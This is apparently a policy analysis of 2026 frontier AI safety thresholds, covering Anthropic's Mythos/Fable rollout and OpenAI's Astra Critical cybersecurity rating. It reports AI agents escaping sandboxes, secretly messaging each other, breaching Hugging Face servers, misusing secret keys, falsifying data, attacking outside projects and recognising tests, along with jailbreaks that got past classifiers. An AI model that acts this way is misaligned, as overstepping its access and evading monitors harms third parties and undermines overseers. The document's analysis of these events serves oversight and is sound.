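"Doubling" here means two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold would require an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

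Anthropic's August report put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two, but in the private version Anthropic wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

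METR's broader study estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of two falls well inside that range, so the study could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it, even with extensive access to the company's data. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the same findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

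Anthropic announced its own decision in its prospectus for investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that document. In the 26 October version, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

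Counting expected progress makes sense because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because the prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

This was also the first real test of the argument about incentives. Anthropic declared its highest research threshold met while preparing to sell shares, which supports the claim that a company will be more candid if candour doesn't force it to stop. But securities law also gives a company strong reasons to disclose risks to investors, so the change in policy may not explain the declaration.

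Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to measures that include ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and Risk Reports with outside review, but it does not require a pause. The policy recommends that any developer that meets the threshold make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

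Anthropic still promises to delay development and release until it can make that argument, but only if it has, or is about to have, a model this capable and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. A developer with close rivals will rarely have such evidence, so the promise is least likely to apply when competition is most intense.

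## The restricted release of Claude Mythos and the June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, although no threshold in its policy required this. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, so the company gave it only to selected organisations for finding and repairing flaws. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model to the public with new safeguards. Three days after that, a US government order led the company to switch the newer model off worldwide.

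### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff were the first users of Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour review of its behaviour, the first the company had run before letting staff use a model widely. Internal use began on 24 February, the day Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy. The review did not prevent every problem. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. The model did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

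On 7 April the company announced the model and a programme for sharing it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

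Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In a standard test built from 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of them on a single attempt, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers found that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours.

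However, the simulated networks had no active defences. The model also failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated test computer). The tests were therefore strong evidence that the model would help attackers against weakly defended organisations. They were less informative about well-defended ones, though unknown flaws in every major operating system would threaten those too.

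According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The version of the policy then in force did not mention cyberattacks, and Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risks it did cover remained low. The policy would apparently have allowed a general release that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous. The policy also contained no condition for ending the restriction.

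The company did have to publish a discussion of how the new model changed its assessment of those risks, and it included one in the system card. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this came too late under the policy's timing rule. The objection depends on when deployment began. Anthropic published the card on 7 April, but by its own account many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

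Anthropic said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs before releasing it more widely. It planned to test new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. It then released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged Opus 4.7 was weaker than the model it was withholding.

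### One model, two products

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the original 50 or so. The first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built.

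A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released the model to everyone and called its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch, so rapid progress is plausible. The company may also have accepted less precision. On 2 June it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but those it launched were deliberately broad and blocked a lot of harmless work. Anthropic had never published a standard for "robust", so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved enough or the company had lowered its requirements.

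Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the new safeguards, and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Without those safeguards, the model was modestly better at cyberattacks than Mythos Preview. Anthropic was therefore relying on the safeguards to make a more dangerous model acceptable, rather than waiting for a safer one.

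Classifiers checked whether each request to Fable concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it did, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest requests. Other classifiers looked for attempts to copy Fable's abilities by training a rival on its answers, and for work on building other frontier models. Anthropic also kept all traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

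Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups with dangerous biological work, though it thought the model fell short of its threshold for new kinds of weapons. It was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, so Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus.

The main test of the safeguards was whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Outsiders paid to look for one spent more than 1,000 hours without success. If such jailbreaks turned up at random about once every 330 hours, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of finding none in 1,000 hours (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Ten equally skilled attackers working full time would put in 330 hours within a week. Anthropic later said that all testing totaled thousands of hours, which makes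 such a high rate less likely, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic thought complete protection was probably impossible and aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough for it to catch them.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off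 access for everyone.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse such a model. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital's security team lost access.

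The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account, though from the company's side. Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic replied that this was a narrow jailbreak of little consequence. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and every model could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that Amazon's method had only gotten requests of that kind through. It said that no developer could release anything new if the government recalled models over findings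 like this.

The opposing case is also reasonable. Only safeguards separated the public from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without them. If researchers had got past those safeguards by the third day after launch, others might get further, so even a harmless first result would be a warning. The seriousness of that warning depends on whether the method could be extended to dangerous tasks. This can't be determined by comparing the results with those of weaker models, because the comparison covers only what the method had produced so far.

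Even on this view, the order was broader than the problem. The bypass concerned Fable's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had permission to look for flaws. Those users lost access to the model for two weeks. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview if they still had access to it.

### How the government lifted the order

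Access returned in two steps, the first on 26 June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The approval covered only a set of American organisations, and the letter did not mention Fable. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had been able to use Mythos earlier that month.

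The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day (Fortune, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Their opinion of the old safeguards would make the order harder to justify in hindsight, but only Anthropic has reported it.

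Anthropic announced four commitments at the same time:

- It would give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.
- It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

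The company described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It did not say whether the government had made any of them a condition of lifting the order. Three days earlier, Wingrove and Metz had reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials.

Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* argues that the main lesson of the episode was that there was no set process for approving frontier models. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and transparent procedure.

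Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, also began drafting a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The draft criteria are how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Such a score would have given both sides something definite to argue about in June. But their actual disagreement was over what justifies taking a model offline, and the draft does not yet set a threshold for that.

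### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Over the next five months, Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards and let more organisations apply for Mythos. It began with the biology classifier. Anthropic said in August that it had made this classifier very broad at first because waiting for a more precise version would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts. The revised safeguards interrupted harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often, but requests about life sciences research still went to Opus.

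Anthropic also shared some of the model's abilities without giving direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code for flaws and suggest repairs. Customers received the findings but could not ask the model for anything else. This would make it much harder for a malicious customer to get an attack written, although a list of flaws would still help someone who planned to attack the scanned code. Anthropic restricted the tool to code the customer owned.

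When Fable 5.1 followed in September, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that anyone could now use Fable to look for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. This allowed most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, except for their single demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic expected its cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt programmers about 60% less often.

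Mythos 5.1 was available through two trusted access programmes. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gave researchers safeguards suited to professional biology and left all other safeguards in place. The Cyber Verification Program already offered security teams weaker models with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos. On 6 October the company divided the cyber programme into three tiers so teams could apply for the level of access their work needed. Glasswing members moved into the Specialized Access tier.

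The current versions date from 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the same division, in which one underlying model is available to the public with strong safeguards and to everyone else by application. By then the danger was no longer confined to Mythos models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test of rediscovering known software flaws in which Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 81% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78%. A restriction tied to the Mythos name would have missed Opus 5.5, but the cyber programme covers both it and the smaller Sonnet 5.5.

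### What Anthropic measured at each stage

The table lists each stage of this deployment, the evidence Anthropic had reported by then, and what it said had to happen before the next stage.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Evidence reported | Stated condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff | 24-hour review of the model's behaviour | None published |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Tests of hacking ability, flaws found | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs |
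| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Over 10,000 serious flaws found by the first group | "Highly robust" safeguards, not yet built |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5 | Jailbreak tests, share of sessions affected | Fewer harmless requests blocked |
| September | The public, with looser safeguards (Fable 5.1) | Fewer harmless requests blocked, no critical jailbreak found | Vetting for access to Mythos |

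In April, Anthropic announced what kind of progress it was waiting for, and it then worked on that problem. But none of the conditions included a number or a test that the safeguards had to pass. The company could have said, for example, that it would release the model after 3,000 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak. That figure would have been somewhat arbitrary, but anyone could have checked whether Anthropic had met it.

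Anthropic also learned more from the stages about usefulness than about harm. Work with the first partners showed that the model could find flaws faster than people could repair them, and public use of Fable showed how often the classifiers interfered with use. Anthropic could learn little about how criminals would behave from the restricted stage, because its users were vetted companies with good reasons to cooperate. During that stage, Anthropic monitored requests for misuse but did not block them, so that defenders could work freely. This meant it could not learn from these users how well blocking would withstand a determined attacker. The jailbreak tests addressed that question more directly than the partners' use.

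The published figures also don't show how many attacks the restriction prevented. The total of more than 10,000 counts flaws found, whether or not anyone has repaired them, and attackers can still find any unrepaired flaw.

### Defenders and large firms

The argument for restricting Mythos is that defenders needed time. A decades-old flaw in widely used software is a danger to everyone once a cheap tool can find it. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If the developers of operating systems and browsers could repair the worst flaws in that time, all their users would be safer, including those who had never heard of Glasswing. Starting with the organisations whose software had the most users made sense. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect over 100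 million people.

How much this helped depended on repairs, and by June Anthropic itself described checking, disclosing and fixing flaws as the bottleneck. A six-month head start is worth little to a hospital that takes a year to install an update. Glasswing also provided far more in free use of the model than in money for open-source maintainers. Anthropic later added $35 million in credits for open-source security, which could pay for automated repairs but not for volunteers' time.

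The main objection is that Anthropic chose its partners largely from the richest firms in the industry. Nolan (2026) described the first recipients as "Big Tech and cybersecurity firms". Some sell security products, which they could improve with a model their smaller competitors could not buy. Tech Jacks Solutions, a small trade site, asked who governs a coalition whose members all compete with one another. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* called the programme Anthropic's "most concrete enterprise moat" when the company was preparing to sell shares. Fable's filters against copying the model and building rival ones also protect Anthropic's business, whatever their effect on safety.

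None of this shows that the danger was a pretext. Outside testers had confirmed the model's abilities, and Anthropic gave up months of public sales by holding it back. But a justified restriction can still exclude people who should have access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need the best defensive tools, and about 200 had them in June. Smaller firms had to wait for the public version, the scanning tool in August or the wider application process in October.

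The government's order made access less equal between countries. The June expansion had included organisations in more than 15 countries, among them suppliers of power, water and healthcare. When Mythos 5 returned, only American organisations could use it. The same restriction applied to Mythos 5.1 when it launched in September. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit foreign partners.

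In April Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects like this one, but in November organisations that wanted Mythos 5.2 still applied to the company.

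## OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold and GPT-6 Astra

When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, its policy had no threshold for hacking ability, although OpenAI had set one in 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy, has a top level called Critical, which in cybersecurity means roughly that a model can break into well-protected systems on its own. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached this level. The company paused some of its work and added safeguards. Twenty-seven days later, it released Astra to the public with a Critical rating.

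### What the framework required

OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI would rate each model without safeguards and then with them. It could release a model only if the safeguarded version was rated medium or below, and only models rated high or below "can be developed further".

So even in 2023, OpenAI could continue training a model rated critical, and eventually release it, if the safeguards were good enough. One of the document's worked examples closely resembles what happened in 2026. In the example, OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach critical in cybersecurity within six months. It stops training until it has safeguards that would keep the rating at high. An outside auditor, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, confirms this before training takes the model past the threshold.

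OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two lower levels and the second rating, and changed part of the definition of Critical. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about, and an exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, first route | Without human help, finds and exploits zero-days of every severity "across all software projects" | The same, but "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
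| Critical, second route | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal | Unchanged |
| Further development | Safeguards must bring the rating down to high | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Release | Safeguards must bring the rating down to medium | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

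The new definition is easier to meet because it does not require a model to defeat all software, so the 2025 rule applies sooner. But the condition for release became harder to check. The 2023 version defined a medium model as one that could make skilled attackers much faster, for example by halving the time they needed, but could not develop valuable exploits against hardened targets by itself. Evaluators could test a safeguarded model against that description. The 2025 version defines severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but gives no figure for how unlikely it must be. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch called the new version clearer overall, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally did not state a level of assurance and so committed the company to little.

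An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU, but this left the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. It therefore judged Astra by the rules of April 2025.

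### The July incident

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. It also gave that rating to GPT-5.6, a family of three models. At the US government's request, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group before releasing it on 9 July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol, the strongest of the three, could find flaws and write pieces of exploits, but in tests it could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself.

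Within days, OpenAI's own models had broken into another company, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. OpenAI was running several models, with reduced safeguards, on a set of very hard hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Many agents (copies of a model working through separate tasks) were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. They used an internal service for installing software to reach the internet and to leave each other messages.

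The agents then searched for answers to their exercises. One found leaked passwords for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By 12 July, agents had combined these with zero-days to gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Most of the agents were copies of a research model, about the size of Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release. Sol agents also reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data, but Astra was not involved.

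The incident raises doubts about the ratings. Without human direction, a model about the size of Sol had done something close to what the second route to Critical describes. Hugging Face may have been easier to break into than the hardened targets in OpenAI's tests. But the agents had also shared what they found, and a test that sets one agent against one target would miss what many agents can do together.

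The framework already required safeguards against misbehaving models in any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High level. But at the time, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training or test run in which models used tools. One internal team had noticed some of the forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how significant this activity was. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that these safeguards would have prevented the incident.

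### The pause

OpenAI described its response to the July incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) also linked the pause to the incident.

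Separately, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, tighter network restrictions and encryption of the model's weights. Automated monitors would check Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

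OpenAI estimated that monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The measures also kept the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

Outsiders cannot tell whether this was the halt the framework called for, because the August announcements did not call the new requirements a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped the work on Astra that fell short of the requirements and continued the rest. That followed the framework if the requirements were the Critical standard. If they were a stopgap, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra until the standard existed.

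### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. The main evidence came from tests on widely used software, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes in more detail. Experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it had an exploit that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer. The experts found this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

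In its own tests, the security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra also found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI could have used Irregular's result as an excuse to choose the lower rating. It chose the higher one, as a company should if it treats the threshold as a warning. Astra would probably not have qualified by the first route under the 2023 definition, because it could not defeat all software.

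### The safety evidence at release

OpenAI had two dangers to address: people could misuse Astra, or Astra could do harm without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse misuse more reliably. In a set of tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). OpenAI therefore also relied on classifiers, account monitoring and limits on access. It released Astra to the public without the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, which it planned to give first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a trusted access programme called Daybreak Blue.

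The evidence on unauthorised behaviour came from OpenAI and two outside testers: the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety lab that looks for deception in AI models.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 of 54,218 | 34 of 54,218 |
| Attacks on planted targets outside the assigned hacking task | OpenAI | 55% | None |
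| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work, with the usual instructions | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |
| Attacks on outside software projects in a simulated hacking exercise, internet use not mentioned | AI Security Institute | Not given | 60 of 499 |
| The same, with internet use more explicitly forbidden | AI Security Institute | Not given | 2 of 500 |

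The largest test replayed tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last step and had each model redo that step, while another AI model simulated the computer's responses. A monitor then scored the behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 meant behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case that scored 3, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

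Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. Because the counts are small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Astra still received a serious flag about once in 1,600 tasks. Neither model received a 4, the score for behaviour that is part of a broader harmful plan, but a test of this size can miss very rare failures.

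The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. In 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, while Sol's did in 2.8%. The reduction was still about 57% after excluding tasks where either model showed such signs, so suspicion visible in the reasoning does not explain it. But OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning was less informative to monitors than that of earlier models, so part of the reduction may come from the monitor missing misbehaviour.

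The outside results are harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute's exercise resembled the July incident, with very hard tasks and internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. In 12% of runs where the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside projects, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. OpenAI's own test based on the incident had found no attacks, but it covered only two planted services. The institute noted that Astra often suspected the exercise was simulated. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only targets it correctly recognises as fake, which the institute was still investigating.

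Apollo had three days for its tests. At the two highest reasoning settings, 41% and 51% of Astra's samples included a mention of being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Together, these tests give good evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol under similar conditions, but much weaker evidence that it behaved well enough for a model with its abilities. Sol's part in the July incident makes it a low standard for comparison, and a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves.

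### Did the threshold work?

OpenAI's defenders can argue that the Critical threshold was meant to make the company build safeguards before going ahead with a model, and that it did so with Astra. Before release, OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day, paused work that fell short of the new requirements, and held back its largest training run until they were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. It also limited public access to the most dangerous abilities. Both versions of the framework allowed a Critical model to go ahead once it had adequate safeguards, so the release does not by itself show that OpenAI broke its commitment.

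Critics can reply that a condition restrains a company only if the company can fail to meet it. The 2023 rule set such a condition by requiring that the model be rated medium with its safeguards on. OpenAI gave no comparable rating for Astra. It specified the new requirements, decided that Astra met them and approved the release, all within a month. Anthropic had openly dropped its implied promise to pause, whereas OpenAI kept the word "halt" in its policy but continued developing Astra under stricter controls.

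It is also hard to know how much of OpenAI's response the threshold caused. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident and did not depend on Astra's rating. Many of the later controls addressed both problems. Axios reported that OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach. OpenAI might have taken similar steps without the threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

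The published record indicates that the threshold served as a warning and that OpenAI acted on it. Nothing published so far shows that the company would have withheld Astra if the safeguards had proved too weak.

Internal records could help settle whether the threshold was a real constraint. It was if OpenAI set pass marks for the safeguards before testing them. If OpenAI set them after seeing the results, it may have fitted the standard to the safeguards it already had. A record of the Safety Advisory Group rejecting an earlier version of Astra, or of a failed safeguard delaying the release, would be stronger evidence of a constraint. A list separating the work stopped because of the July incident from the work stopped because of Astra's rating would show what the threshold added.

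Outsiders could also apply the 2023 rule by trying to make the public version of Astra, with all its safeguards, develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened systems. If they succeeded, the release would have failed the rule. If skilled attackers with plenty of time failed repeatedly, that would suggest the safeguards had done what the rule required, whatever OpenAI's reasons for adding them. The lack of known attacks since September is much weaker evidence, because attackers may not have tried very hard or may not have been caught.

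If OpenAI's rewritten framework states in advance what a safeguarded model must be unable to do, it will set a requirement that the next model could fail. If it instead raises the definition of Critical above Astra's level, or removes the halt without replacing it with a measurable condition, the critics will have the stronger argument.

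## How to calculate when to withhold

Neither the Michigan doctors nor OpenAI published a calculation of where their limits should fall. Medicine already had a method for this before the Michigan series. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows how to calculate how likely a patient must be to benefit before a doctor should treat. A developer deciding whether to release a model can use the same arithmetic, but the probabilities are much harder to estimate.

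### The treatment threshold

Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a patient has a disease, and the treatment helps people who have it but harms people who don't. The decision depends on three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease and so stands to benefit.
- *B* is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, meaning how much better the outcome is with treatment than without it.
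- *H* is the harm of treating a patient who does not have the disease, meaning how much worse the outcome is with treatment than without it.

Treatment gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *H* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The doctor should then treat a patient with a 15% chance of having the disease, even though the treatment probably won't help that patient.

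Pauker and Kassirer also considered a doctor who could run a test first. If the test carries some risk or is sometimes wrong, there are two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. A test is worth its risk only if the result could change the decision. A brain scan before ECMO could change it, because a severe bleed rules ECMO out.

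The formula does not quite fit ECMO itself. Doctors already know that the infant's lungs have failed, and they are unsure only whether the infant will die. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain that the original formula counts the same outcomes twice when the condition is defined by what the treatment is meant to prevent, as in "80% likely to die". They treat the disease as certain and ask how high the risk without treatment has to be:

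M > H ÷ R

Here *M* is the risk of death without treatment, and *R* is the proportion of those deaths that treatment prevents. *H* is now the probability that treatment causes harm, multiplied by how bad that harm is compared with death.

In the UK trial, infants referred for ECMO had 0.55 times the controls' risk of death, so *R* was 0.45. Suppose ECMO also left an extra 20% of infants with severe brain injury, and their parents considered this half as bad as death. *H* would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. ECMO would then be justified for any infant whose risk of death without it was above 0.1 ÷ 0.45, or 22%. *H* must leave out fatal bleeds, because the trial's death rates already include them.

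Nobody knows *R* for infants born at 32 weeks. If *R* were only 0.1, the threshold in this example would be 100%, and ECMO would be wrong for every such infant, however ill. Younger infants' high risk of dying without ECMO is a reason to offer it, so an age limit needs evidence that ECMO works less well or does more damage in them.

### How much survival would justify ECMO

Comparing survival directly is often easier. If 20% of a group of infants would survive without ECMO, then ECMO is justified when survival with it, discounted for brain injury, is higher than 20%. The discount is the share of survivors with a severe injury, multiplied by how bad that injury is compared with death. The table gives the survival rate that ECMO must exceed to be justified. It assumes that infants who survive without ECMO have no such injuries, which biases the comparison against ECMO.

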